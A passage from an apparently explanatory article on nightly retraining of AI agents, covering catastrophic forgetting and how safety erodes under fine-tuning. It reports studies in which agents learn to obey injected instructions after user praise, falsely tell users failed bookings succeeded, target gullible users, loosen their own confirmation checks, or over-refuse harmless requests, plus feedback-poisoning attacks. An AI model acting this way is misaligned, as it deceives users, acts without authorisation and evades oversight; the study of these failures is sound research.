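Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the policy. Suppose the assistant writes an acceptable time in only 8% of its log entries. In 6% it gives an offset such as +02:00, and in 2% it converts the time to UTC and ends it with Z. Reinforcement learning that rewards both forms equally raises them in proportion, to 75% and 25%. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one is log(1/0.08), or about 2.5. If the assistant imitates examples that all end in Z, that form rises from 2% to 100%, and the divergence is log(1/0.02), or about 3.9. Both methods make the assistant always write an acceptable time, but imitation moves it further from the original policy. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient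 training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one.

The researchers tested whether divergence predicts forgetting on a toy problem with the same structure. A small network learned to recognise pictures of clothes and digits, then trained further on telling even digits from odd ones, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. The KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the original model's answers, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Averaging over the new model's answers gave 93%. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

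Shenfeld and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the effect of the answers' source from that of the training method. In the toy problem, they calculated which correct labels lay closest to the network's original preferences. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that used other models' wrong answers as bad examples preserved them about as poorly as supervised fine-tuning, so learning from failures doesn't explain GRPO's advantage.

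### Objections to the on-policy explanation

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) partly replicates the result, with a model of the same size on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the task faster but caused more forgetting and disrupted more of the model's internal circuits. However, KL divergence didn't fully predict the forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence was correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation is based on only six data points.

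A more serious objection is that experiments comparing supervised and reinforcement learning change several things at once. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separated two of them, the source of the answers and the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step). They trained a model with 1 billion weights to learn from one with 8 billion, using answers written by either model. At the lower learning rate, average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whichever model wrote the answers. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. When they tried more learning rates on an arithmetic task, training on the larger model's answers caused slightly less forgetting than training on the smaller model's in nearly every comparison.

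Joshi and colleagues found similar results for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new task's score by 1.03 points but reduced the loss on older abilities by 9.27 points. On chemistry questions, choosing the settings by the new task's score alone raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered scores on older abilities by another 7.1 points.

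These results weaken the case for on-policy data but don't settle it. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs from dozens of settings, so one badly chosen learning rate can't explain their result. Joshi and colleagues reran experiments from other papers, and Piskorz and colleagues had the small model copy a teacher instead of learning from rewards. The main advantage of on-policy training may be that it is less sensitive to badly chosen settings. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, a self-distillation method that trains on the model's own answers tolerated a wider range of learning rates than supervised fine-tuning and did less damage when the rate was too high.

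Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting either. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that handles images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets, because a model may hold on to an old one more easily if its original training already included it. These are average accuracies over the five tasks, in per cent:

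| Training method | Right after each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a later variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO, Luo and colleagues' own method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

GRPO lost half as much as supervised fine-tuning, which fits *RL's Razor*, but 11 points is still a large loss. The KL penalty helped with this model. Across three model sizes, though, it always reduced learning and didn't reliably raise the final score. Luo and colleagues think the reason is that it measures divergence only on the current task. They prove a bound that uses divergence on the old task instead:

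$$|\eta_{old}(\tilde\pi)-\eta_{old}(\pi)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{KL}}$$

The left side is the change in average reward on the old task as the policy goes from π̃ to π. B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum reply length in tokens, and the last term is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1 and replies of up to 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing that average reward falls by less than 0.1 requires a divergence below 0.00002 per token. That limit is too strict to be of much practical use, but the bound shows that an operator should measure divergence on the old tasks rather than the current one.

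### Repaired attempts and reused records

Sleep-Time Training begins each night with supervised training on attempts that an outside model has corrected. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, the risk of forgetting depends on how far those corrections are from what the agent would have written, so adding a missing time zone to the agent's own log entry should be safer than rewriting the whole entry in the outside model's style. A system could ask for several valid corrections and train on the one to which the current agent gives the highest probability. This would imitate the labels that worked best in the toy problem, but it would require more calls to the outside model.

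MetaClaw trains on the agent's own attempts after removing the failures. This resembles the method that used only correct answers and preserved old abilities well on the chemistry questions. But MetaClaw's records may be days old by the time it trains, and CLaaS reuses some examples for up to 50 updates. Shenfeld and colleagues say they didn't study methods that learn from rewards but use older attempts, so their results don't show whether training on reused records preserves old abilities. The learning rate may matter more than the age of the data.

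### Slower training and replay

Reducing the learning rate is the remedy that needs the least extra compute. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduce it only for batches that the model predicts badly, because those can do the most damage in one step. They report 93% less forgetting on average, with the same performance on the new tasks.

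Training in small steps takes longer, which matters if the agent is idle only for a lunch break, and the model may learn too little. When Joshi and colleagues limited the loss in older abilities to 3 points, supervised fine-tuning raised scores on US bar exam questions by only 7.3 points, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation.

The right learning rate is also hard to find without testing old abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor how far the weights had moved distinguished harmful settings from harmless ones. However, testing only three of their nine categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine.

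Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. In this model, supervised training on new examples alone eventually removes the old behaviour, while including 10% old examples keeps it at a 10% share. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), very small models learned English and then Spanish. Replay let them train at a high learning rate and reach the target much sooner, without the forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes. The model can generate the replayed text itself, which avoids storing a user's old records.

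For an agent that learns by trial and error, replay means attempting old tasks again. Sleep-Time Training repeats 20 tasks a night, so adding 20 old ones would roughly double the hour and a half it takes. The system would also have to keep the simulated services for those old tasks. Operators can replay examples of safe behaviour in the same way.

### Penalties on important weights

Luo and colleagues' method, CPO, protects the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, assuming that those tasks depend on them. It needs no old data and little extra computation. The loss with CPO was only 2.4 points, far less than Yu and colleagues' experiment would suggest. The form of the penalty may explain the difference.

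Yu and colleagues penalise the square of each weight's movement. The penalty for moving a weight by 0.01 is then a ten-thousandth of the penalty for moving it by 1, so training can still shift many weights slightly. CPO penalises the absolute distance, which raises that fraction to a hundredth and keeps most protected weights almost still. When Luo and colleagues tried the squared penalty in CPO, the final score was 57.4%, barely above the 55.9% for GSPO with no protection. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so choosing the right weights matters too.

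CPO's list of protected weights grows with every task, which is harmless over five tasks but could be a problem over a year. If each night's update protected a random 1% of the weights, the list would cover 63% of them after 100 nights and 97% after 365. Similar tasks probably move many of the same weights, so the real list would grow more slowly. But an assistant that learns every night would eventually need a way to remove weights from the list.

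### Self-distillation

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) turns example answers into on-policy training by showing them to the teacher copy of the model used in self-distillation. On a tool-use task, the teacher got every answer right, and its divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 after supervised training on the same examples.

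They then trained a model with 7 billion weights on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. However, they had chosen the settings by performance on the new task, the practice Joshi and colleagues criticise. When Joshi and colleagues repeated the first two stages with gentler settings for the tool-use stage, supervised fine-tuning preserved the chemistry skill essentially as well as self-distillation did.

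Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that can make good use of an example. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. Sleep-Time Training already produces corrected attempts that could serve as examples, but its smallest model has 4 billion weights and might gain little.

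### One adapter or several

The title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, sums up the early view of adapters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that standard adapters reduce forgetting in models that represent text rather than write it, and attributes this to the frozen original weights. But *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) describes substantial forgetting when adapters learn from changing or mixed data, and Yu and colleagues' models also forgot when trained with rank-16 adapters.

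The effect of an adapter's rank is less clear. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that rank hardly matters when two tasks change the weights in unrelated directions, but does when the directions are similar. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) predicts that raising the rank beyond the new task's complexity stops improving performance on that task but continues to increase forgetting. This favours a low rank, at least for the simple networks in which the prediction held.

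An operator can avoid some interference by giving each kind of work its own adapter. Mind Lab's *Macaron-V1* (2026) adds four adapters to a frozen base model with 744 billion weights, one each for chat, agent tasks, coding and user interfaces. For each user message, the chat adapter picks which adapter should answer. The chosen adapter writes the reply and then a short summary, which gives the other adapters context for later messages. Retraining the coding adapter doesn't change the base model or the other three adapters.

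Using separate adapters doesn't prevent forgetting within each one. Log entries and calendar bookings would probably both use the agent adapter, so training on one could still harm the other. Retraining the chat adapter is especially risky because it could change which adapter handles a request. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) points out that an earlier system needed a second safeguard against forgetting just for the part that chose adapters. It avoids this by using a selection method that needs no training.

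Separate adapters also take up storage and time. Each of Macaron-V1's four adapters holds 7.7 billion values, or about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per value, so a personal set would take about 62 gigabytes per user. Choosing an adapter and writing the summary add two steps to most replies. Mind Lab didn't compare the four adapters with a single adapter of the same total size. It considers it an open question whether continual learning produces lasting gains.

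### From five tasks to two hundred nights

The task sequences in these experiments have at most five stages, while a nightly system would make 200 updates in less than seven months. Each nightly update is also much smaller than the updates in these experiments. Piskorz and colleagues took 150 training steps in a single run, about as many as Sleep-Time Training would take in a month.

A short sequence of updates can reveal a method that causes severe forgetting, such as supervised fine-tuning at a high learning rate, but it can't reveal a slow loss. If each update lowered the score by 0.1 points, five updates would lower it by half a point, which is too little for most of these tests to detect. Two hundred updates would lower it by 20 points if the loss continued at the same rate. The loss might instead level off or, as the curvature result allows, speed up.

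Short experiments may also exaggerate the danger of forgetting, because they never repeat earlier tasks. A real user's tasks recur, so an assistant that writes log entries every week gets regular practice at them. The abilities most at risk are probably those the user needs once a year, such as preparing a tax return, because the agent doesn't practice them in between and nobody notices the loss until the work is due.

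Researchers could study forgetting with a longer stream of tasks that recur at different intervals. The *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks with five linked assignments each, which would allow hundreds of updates. So far, the CLE Team has tested only agents with frozen weights.

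## Experiments on safety after ordinary training and user feedback

Joshi and colleagues found that a model can lose abilities in later training, including the ability to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even training on ordinary, widely used datasets weakened a chat model's refusals, though harmful examples weakened them more. They were worried about customers who train a model once for their own purposes, but retraining an assistant every night would repeat that risk hundreds of times.

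### Three harmless tasks in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code completion, German-language summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. The training was supervised and used rank-16 adapters, with 5,000 examples per task, none about safety. After each task, they gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and another model judged whether it complied.

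Both models ended up less safe in every order. On average, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. For a third model, Gemma-2-9B, the share rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

The effect of a task depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final task, code. An operator who measures an update's effect on the released model therefore can't assume the effect will be the same after months of other updates.

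Some users would welcome part of the change. Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that only look dangerous fell from 72.4% before training to about 12% afterward. The training seems to have made the models more willing to answer in general.

These models had far more training than an assistant would get in a night. Each task took 936 weight updates, and Sleep-Time Training makes five on a typical night, so one task corresponds to about six months of nightly training. This comparison is rough because the steps differ in size and some use reinforcement learning. But one task was enough to do damage, since Llama's rate had reached 30.4% by the end of the first task when that task was code. The results apply most directly to the part of Sleep-Time Training in which the agent imitates corrected attempts, since that is also supervised training.

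### Replaying safety examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then repeated the training with 500 safety examples mixed into each task's 5,000. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer. A model can learn from such examples in two ways. It can imitate the supplied answers, or it can try to match the released model's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The training loss has a term for each:

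$$L = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(z_\theta, z_0)$$

CE, the cross-entropy, is larger when the model assigns the supplied answer a lower probability. MSE is the average squared difference between the current model's logits, $z_\theta$, and the released model's, $z_0$. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the training. The table shows the results in per cent, averaged over three task orders. "Harmless refused" is the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the model refused.

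| | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Imitating safe answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching the released model | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Imitation made both models much safer than they were at release, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Matching the released model prevented most of the change in either direction, so it also preserved Mistral's faults. Matching looks like the better choice for an assistant that already behaves well, because the operator wants to keep its behaviour rather than improve it. Matching also compares the model with the released version instead of the previous night's version.

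The mix of examples also matters. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate for harmless requests was 11 to 15 percentage points lower, but its answer rate for harmful requests was 1 to 6 points higher. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this in only two task orders.

None of these differences showed up in the task scores. Mistral's final code score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four versions. An operator who checked only these scores would have missed both the loss of safety and the excessive refusals.

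Measuring the model's internal activity wasn't a reliable check either, so a gate needs to test the model's behavior. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and imitating safe answers rotated this direction by almost the same amount (its cosine similarity to the original was 0.74 and 0.72, respectively). Yet the model trained on the tasks alone answered 69.6% of harmful requests, while the one that imitated safe answers answered 1.0%.

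Mixing in safety examples worked less well in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn and measured safety with a score that averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary training, and to 64.8 when a tenth of the data was about safety. The two studies used different safety examples and different measures, so the disagreement is hard to interpret. The starting score is also surprisingly high for a small model from 2023, because it requires at least 74% on truthfulness even with perfect results on the other two parts.

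SafeAnchor itself kept the score at 85.2 and cost only 1.3 points on the new tasks. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safety, and removes those directions from each training step:

$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g$$

The columns of V are the protected directions, and g is the gradient. If the only protected direction is (1, 0) and the gradient is (3, 4), training uses (0, 4). The full method relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety.

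After each task, SafeAnchor also puts 200 harmful requests to the model. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below the original model's, it runs a short repair on safety examples. The repair ran after 3 of 15 training stages. On the hardware that Guo, Wu and Yiu used, finding the protected directions and running the check took about 17 minutes per task, which would fit easily into a night.

SafeAnchor protects only the behaviour shown in its 500 examples, and it checks only whether the model refuses harmful requests. A habit such as asking before overwriting a file would need its own examples and tests.

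### Agents that practise on their own

An agent practising overnight learns from its own attempts with nobody watching. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models from three existing projects that had learned in a similar way. In Absolute-Zero, one model alternately invents and solves coding problems, and learns by reinforcement. AgentGen generates practice environments and planning tasks for an agent with 70 billion weights. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks built around its recent failures.

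All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models did worse on safety tests after this training. The tests covered harmful requests, requests for dangerous code and, for AgentGen, risky situations in tool use. SEAgent became less safe in most of the risk categories that Shao and colleagues tested. It carried out harmful instructions that the original agent had refused and clicked on phishing pages that the original had avoided.

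To see whether the damage builds up, researchers ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights each and tested safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout. At five steps a night, an assistant would reach 200 steps in about six weeks.

These experiments are closer to idle-time updating than the supervised ones, because the models learned from attempting tasks. But some of the Absolute-Zero models started as base versions, which developers haven't yet trained to refuse requests. Their decline in safety may come from a general change in how they respond to prompts rather than the loss of a safety habit. The SEAgent result is more relevant to a personal assistant, because that agent lost caution it had shown before. None of the models in the three projects learned from a user's work or feedback.

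### The user's next message as a reward

OpenClaw-RL learns from users by turning ordinary conversation into rewards (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). After each of the agent's actions, the system waits for the user's reply or a tool's output. A judge model reads the action and what followed, then votes +1, 0 or −1 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward.

If the assistant writes "April 8, 3 pm" in the release log and the user replies "That should be ISO 8601", the judge might vote −1, −1 and 0, for a reward of −1. Because the reply also contains a correction, the judge writes a short hint, such as "Write times in ISO 8601." The system then uses the hint as feedback for self-distillation, much as SDPO does. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" produces a reward but no hint.

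Hints can make training unstable if they change the model's probabilities too much. The system generates several hints and picks the one that best preserves the model's most likely tokens. It also limits how much any one token's change in probability can affect training. It updates the model after every 16 samples, and the user can keep working in the meantime.

OpenClaw-RL takes its reward from the conversation itself, so it needs neither repeated attempts nor a checking program and avoids two of the obstacles MetaClaw faces. But the user's next message shows whether they were pleased, which isn't always the same as whether the agent did well. Suppose the assistant asks whether it may overwrite a file, and the user answers "Obviously, just do it." The judge might count that as a complaint, in which case training would discourage the question. Scoring may also miss good replies more often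 than bad ones, because a satisfied user often leaves without writing a next message to judge, while a dissatisfied user has a reason to continue.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the system with simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. With separate training for each user, the agent took an average of 15.0 sessions to learn the preference, against 15.1 for two systems that kept written memories. When the three users shared one model, it took 10.3 sessions. These experiments measured how fast the agent adapted and did not test whether it stayed safe. The student's case also shows that such a reward favors what the user wants, even when the user wants to pass off an AI's work as their own.

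### Following instructions the user never gave

An agent can learn a dangerous rule even from honest praise. A personal agent reads files, e-mails and chat posts, which may contain instructions written by a third party. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, the third party controls the agent by getting it to obey these instructions without the user's permission. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning from a satisfied user makes the attack more likely to succeed.

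The experiment has two phases. In the first, the user asks the agent to read something and complete the task described in it. The agent does so, the user thanks it, and the agent learns from the exchange. In the second, the user asks only for a report or summary of something new, in which a third-party attacker has written a similar task that the agent should not carry out. The attacker has no influence on the first phase, and the user is never malicious.

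The agent was OpenClaw, and the five tasks were creating a file, creating a document in an online drive, messaging a colleague, adding a colleague to a channel after reading an e-mail, and doing the same after reading a chat post. In one set of runs, OpenClaw-RL trained an adapter for 64 updates. In another, MetaClaw wrote skills from 12 conversations without changing the weights. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the unauthorised task. The table shows how often it did, as a percentage averaged over the five tasks.

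| Model | Weight training: before | Weight training: after | Written skills: before | Written skills: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2 | 18.5 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2 | 46.5 | 4.7 | 53.5 |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | Not tested | 11.0 | 38.5 |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Weight training made the attack more successful in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Most of the increase for Qwen3.8-27B came from messaging, where the attack's success rate rose from zero to 77.5%. In another combination, training damaged an ability the user wanted. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B added a colleague to a channel 95.4% of the time when the user asked for it after reading an e-mail, but this fell to 5.7% after training.

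The change can also be sudden. On the online drive task, GPT-OSS-120B followed the planted instruction in 27.5% of cases after 24 updates and 75.0% after 32. In Sleep-Time Training, eight updates take less than two nights, so an operator who tested the agent once a month could miss the change for weeks.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call the cause "authorization conflation". In the first phase, the user always asks the agent to complete the task in the file, so the conversations fit the rule "do what the file says if the user asks for it" and the rule "do what the file says" equally well. Praise for the completed task reinforces the action but doesn't distinguish between the two rules. After training, GPT-OSS-120B created the drive document every time, whether or not the user had asked for it.

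They tested this explanation with written skills, using Qwen3.8-27B and the file-creation task. After twelve conversations in which the user praised the agent for completing the task in the file, it carried out 35.8% of unauthorised tasks. When the user criticised it for doing so, the rate was zero. Adding twelve conversations in which the agent reported the contents of files that contained no instructions hardly helped (35.0%). But when the added files contained a task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone, the rate fell to 5.8%. The agent seems to need examples of both completing a task in a file and leaving one alone. This remedy hasn't been tested with weight training, where the contrast might be harder or easier to learn.

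A standard defence puts markers around everything a tool returns and tells the agent not to act on it without the user's permission. This reduced the rate at which agents followed the planted instruction from 95.0% to 37.5% after weight training and from 97.5% to 47.5% with written skills. The untrained agents had never followed it, so the defence fell well short of restoring the original behaviour.

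Those rates, like the ones in the previous experiment, are for Qwen3.8-27B on the file-creation task. In the main experiment, the rate for the same model and task was only 3.3% after weight training and zero with written skills. The result evidently depends heavily on the details of the run, so any one of these figures is an unreliable estimate of the risk for a real assistant, although the average rose for every model.

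Of the weight-training experiments here, this one most closely resembles the use of a personal assistant, because it used real agent software, adapters, reinforcement learning and rewards from a user's messages. It differs from ordinary use mainly in that each agent repeatedly practised one kind of task with a simulated user who always thanked it. It also tested weight training and written skills separately, whereas MetaClaw's default mode uses both. Wang, Liu and colleagues leave that combination to future work.

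A gate based on the user's own tasks would probably not catch this fault, because the agent can improve by the usual measure and still have it. With written skills, GPT-OSS-20B went from delivering 44.2% of the requested summaries on one task to 97.5%, but it also added someone to a channel without permission in 62.5% of the test conversations.

### Winning approval by deceiving the user

Rewarding an agent for user approval can also teach it to mislead the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. The model held a batch of conversations, the users rated them, training adjusted the weights, and the updated model held the next batch. The training method, KTO, uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Although this was a chat model, alternating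 between use and training resembles a nightly update schedule.

In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned within a few rounds to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

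When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful answers, while it continued to give the other 98% sound advice. The descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible, but the result held without the hints. The model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

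A personal adapter could make this worse, as Williams and colleagues note briefly. A shared model has to learn which users will reward a bad answer, and the other users' ratings discourage such answers. But if an adapter is trained on only one person's ratings, and that person rewards false reports of success because they can't see the error, every relevant reward reinforces false reporting.

Safety examples helped much less in Williams and colleagues' experiments than in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's. Even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour barely decreased. The model scored better on the standard tests, so the examples mainly made the problem harder to detect. They probably helped so little because learning to refuse dangerous requests doesn't teach a model to admit that a booking failed.

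They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to detect. Both remedies helped in some settings, but neither solved the problem in all of them.

Williams and colleagues designed these settings so that honest help would earn worse ratings, and they call one of them unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what approval-based training can produce when ratings are misleading, but they don't measure how often that happens. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which real people gave the feedback and models learned to convince them that wrong answers were right. Companies have also found models exploiting user approval in live products.

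The booking case matters most for an agent with tools, because the user often sees only the agent's report of what it did. The system has the tool's actual output, so a reward that also used that output could penalise a false report of success. OpenClaw-RL's judge scores the result of a tool call, but it scores the agent's reply to the user by the user's next message, so a false report could still earn a reward.

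### Feedback planted by hostile users

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false or unsafe answer, then rates that answer highly. Later training can then reinforce the answer for all users.

One experiment trained small chat models on 2,000 rated examples, a tenth of them from an attacker. Given a choice of two answers, the main test model then picked a false claim about a made-up animal up to 65% of the time, up from 5% before training. When asked to write code, it used an insecure setting in 60% of its solutions. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

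Ordinary feedback from other users gave little protection against the attack, whose effect depended mainly on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the total. With 100 planted examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any planted feedback.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to state a false fact without being offered it as a choice. Even when half of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, the model repeated the falsehood in only 16% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do, such as writing insecure code, than to teach it a fact that contradicts what it knows. The effects were also smaller with DPO, another training method.

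Giving each user a personal adapter limits this danger, since a hostile user can spoil only their own. The danger returns when many people share one adapter, which is also how OpenClaw-RL learned fastest. An operator who pools feedback to speed up learning therefore needs to limit how much any one account contributes. These experiments used preference training on chat models, so they do not show how easily an attacker could change an agent's actions.

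### Written notes can weaken safety too

An operator can't avoid these problems simply by leaving the weights unchanged. Shao and colleagues gave a coding model with 480 billion weights a set of notes on strategies that had worked in earlier, legitimate software repairs. With the notes, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes may have led the model to treat every request as another coding problem.

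Everyday conversation can have a similar effect on an agent's notes. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran simulated 24-turn conversations with OpenClaw, using four models. The user was never hostile, yet the agent turned passing requests into permanent rules, such as needing less confirmation or acting more independently. The researchers scored each change to the notes by how much it loosened confirmation requirements, widened tool use or removed other checks on the agent.

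Ordinary conversations scored between 3.90 and 6.66, depending on the model. The same conversations with one planted malicious instruction had about the same average score, and scored slightly lower for two of the four models. Either routine chat causes most of the damage, or the score isn't very sensitive to a deliberate attack. The score is based on what the agent wrote down, so it isn't a measure of how often the agent would do something harmful.

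Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, looked at the agent's later behaviour instead. The benchmark has 48 task sequences for a personal assistant that can revise its instructions, memory or tools. In the first part of a sequence, the agent can learn a useful lesson from experience, and in the second, it gets a task where applying that lesson would be unsafe. For example, an agent that has learned to include complete access details in one setting might send them to someone who doesn't need them.

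With all three models tested, the agents that revised themselves violated safety rules on tasks that an otherwise identical agent handled safely. The revised agents also completed more of these tasks in all but one comparison. Das and colleagues searched for such cases by rewriting the tasks until the revised agent failed and the original did not, or until they reached a limit. Their results therefore show that ordinary feedback can cause these failures, but not how common they are.

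Xu and colleagues also tested a remedy in which another model reviewed every change to the notes after a conversation and undid the dangerous ones. This brought their harm score close to zero, but it also undid many harmless changes. An adapter doesn't allow such selective repair, so if it fails a test, the operator usually has to discard the useful changes along with the harmful ones.

### Training an agent to be more careful

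Training can also make an agent safer, as it did when CLaaS rewarded an agent for keeping its rules under attack. After training to imitate refusals, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models were far less likely to answer harmful requests than at release. When users praised an agent for ignoring unauthorised tasks, their feedback removed most of the fault that earlier praise had caused. In each case, the training directly rewarded or demonstrated the safe behaviour.

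Training can also make a model too cautious. Mistral learned to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones, and an assistant trained only on examples of not acting might stop carrying out tasks the user wants. Wang, Liu and colleagues avoided this by including examples of both acting and not acting. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests also suggest that a balanced training set helps.

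An overnight system could produce such pairs from the day's work. If the user asked the assistant to read a file and carry out the task in it, the system could repeat that request in simulated services, then repeat it again asking the assistant only to read the file. The assistant would earn a reward for doing the task in the first version and for not doing it in the second. The same approach would work for overwriting files, with one version in which the user has already given permission and one in which the assistant has to ask, which would require a simulated user to answer.

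Including safety examples would add little to each night's work. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used one safety example for every ten task examples. At that ratio, Sleep-Time Training would add 24 safety examples to the 240 attempts it makes each night. The system would also need to keep some pairs out of training to test the new weights.

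## Records from live services and the rules for changed models

Two companies have described what happened when they trained a model on feedback from real users and put the result back into service. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this several times a day with its coding agent, Composer. OpenAI did it in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days. Both companies updated one shared model on a release cycle, whether or not any particular user was away. Their experience is still relevant to idle-time updating, because a system that retrains overnight also has to choose rewards, test new weights and undo bad updates.

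### A new version of Composer every five hours

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. A simulated computer can closely match a real one, but as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out, the person using it is much harder to imitate. In March 2026 they described how Cursor also trains Composer on the work it does for customers:

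1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The trainer adjusts the model's weights, all of them rather than just an adapter.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If there are no significant regressions, the new version goes into service and starts producing the next batch of data.

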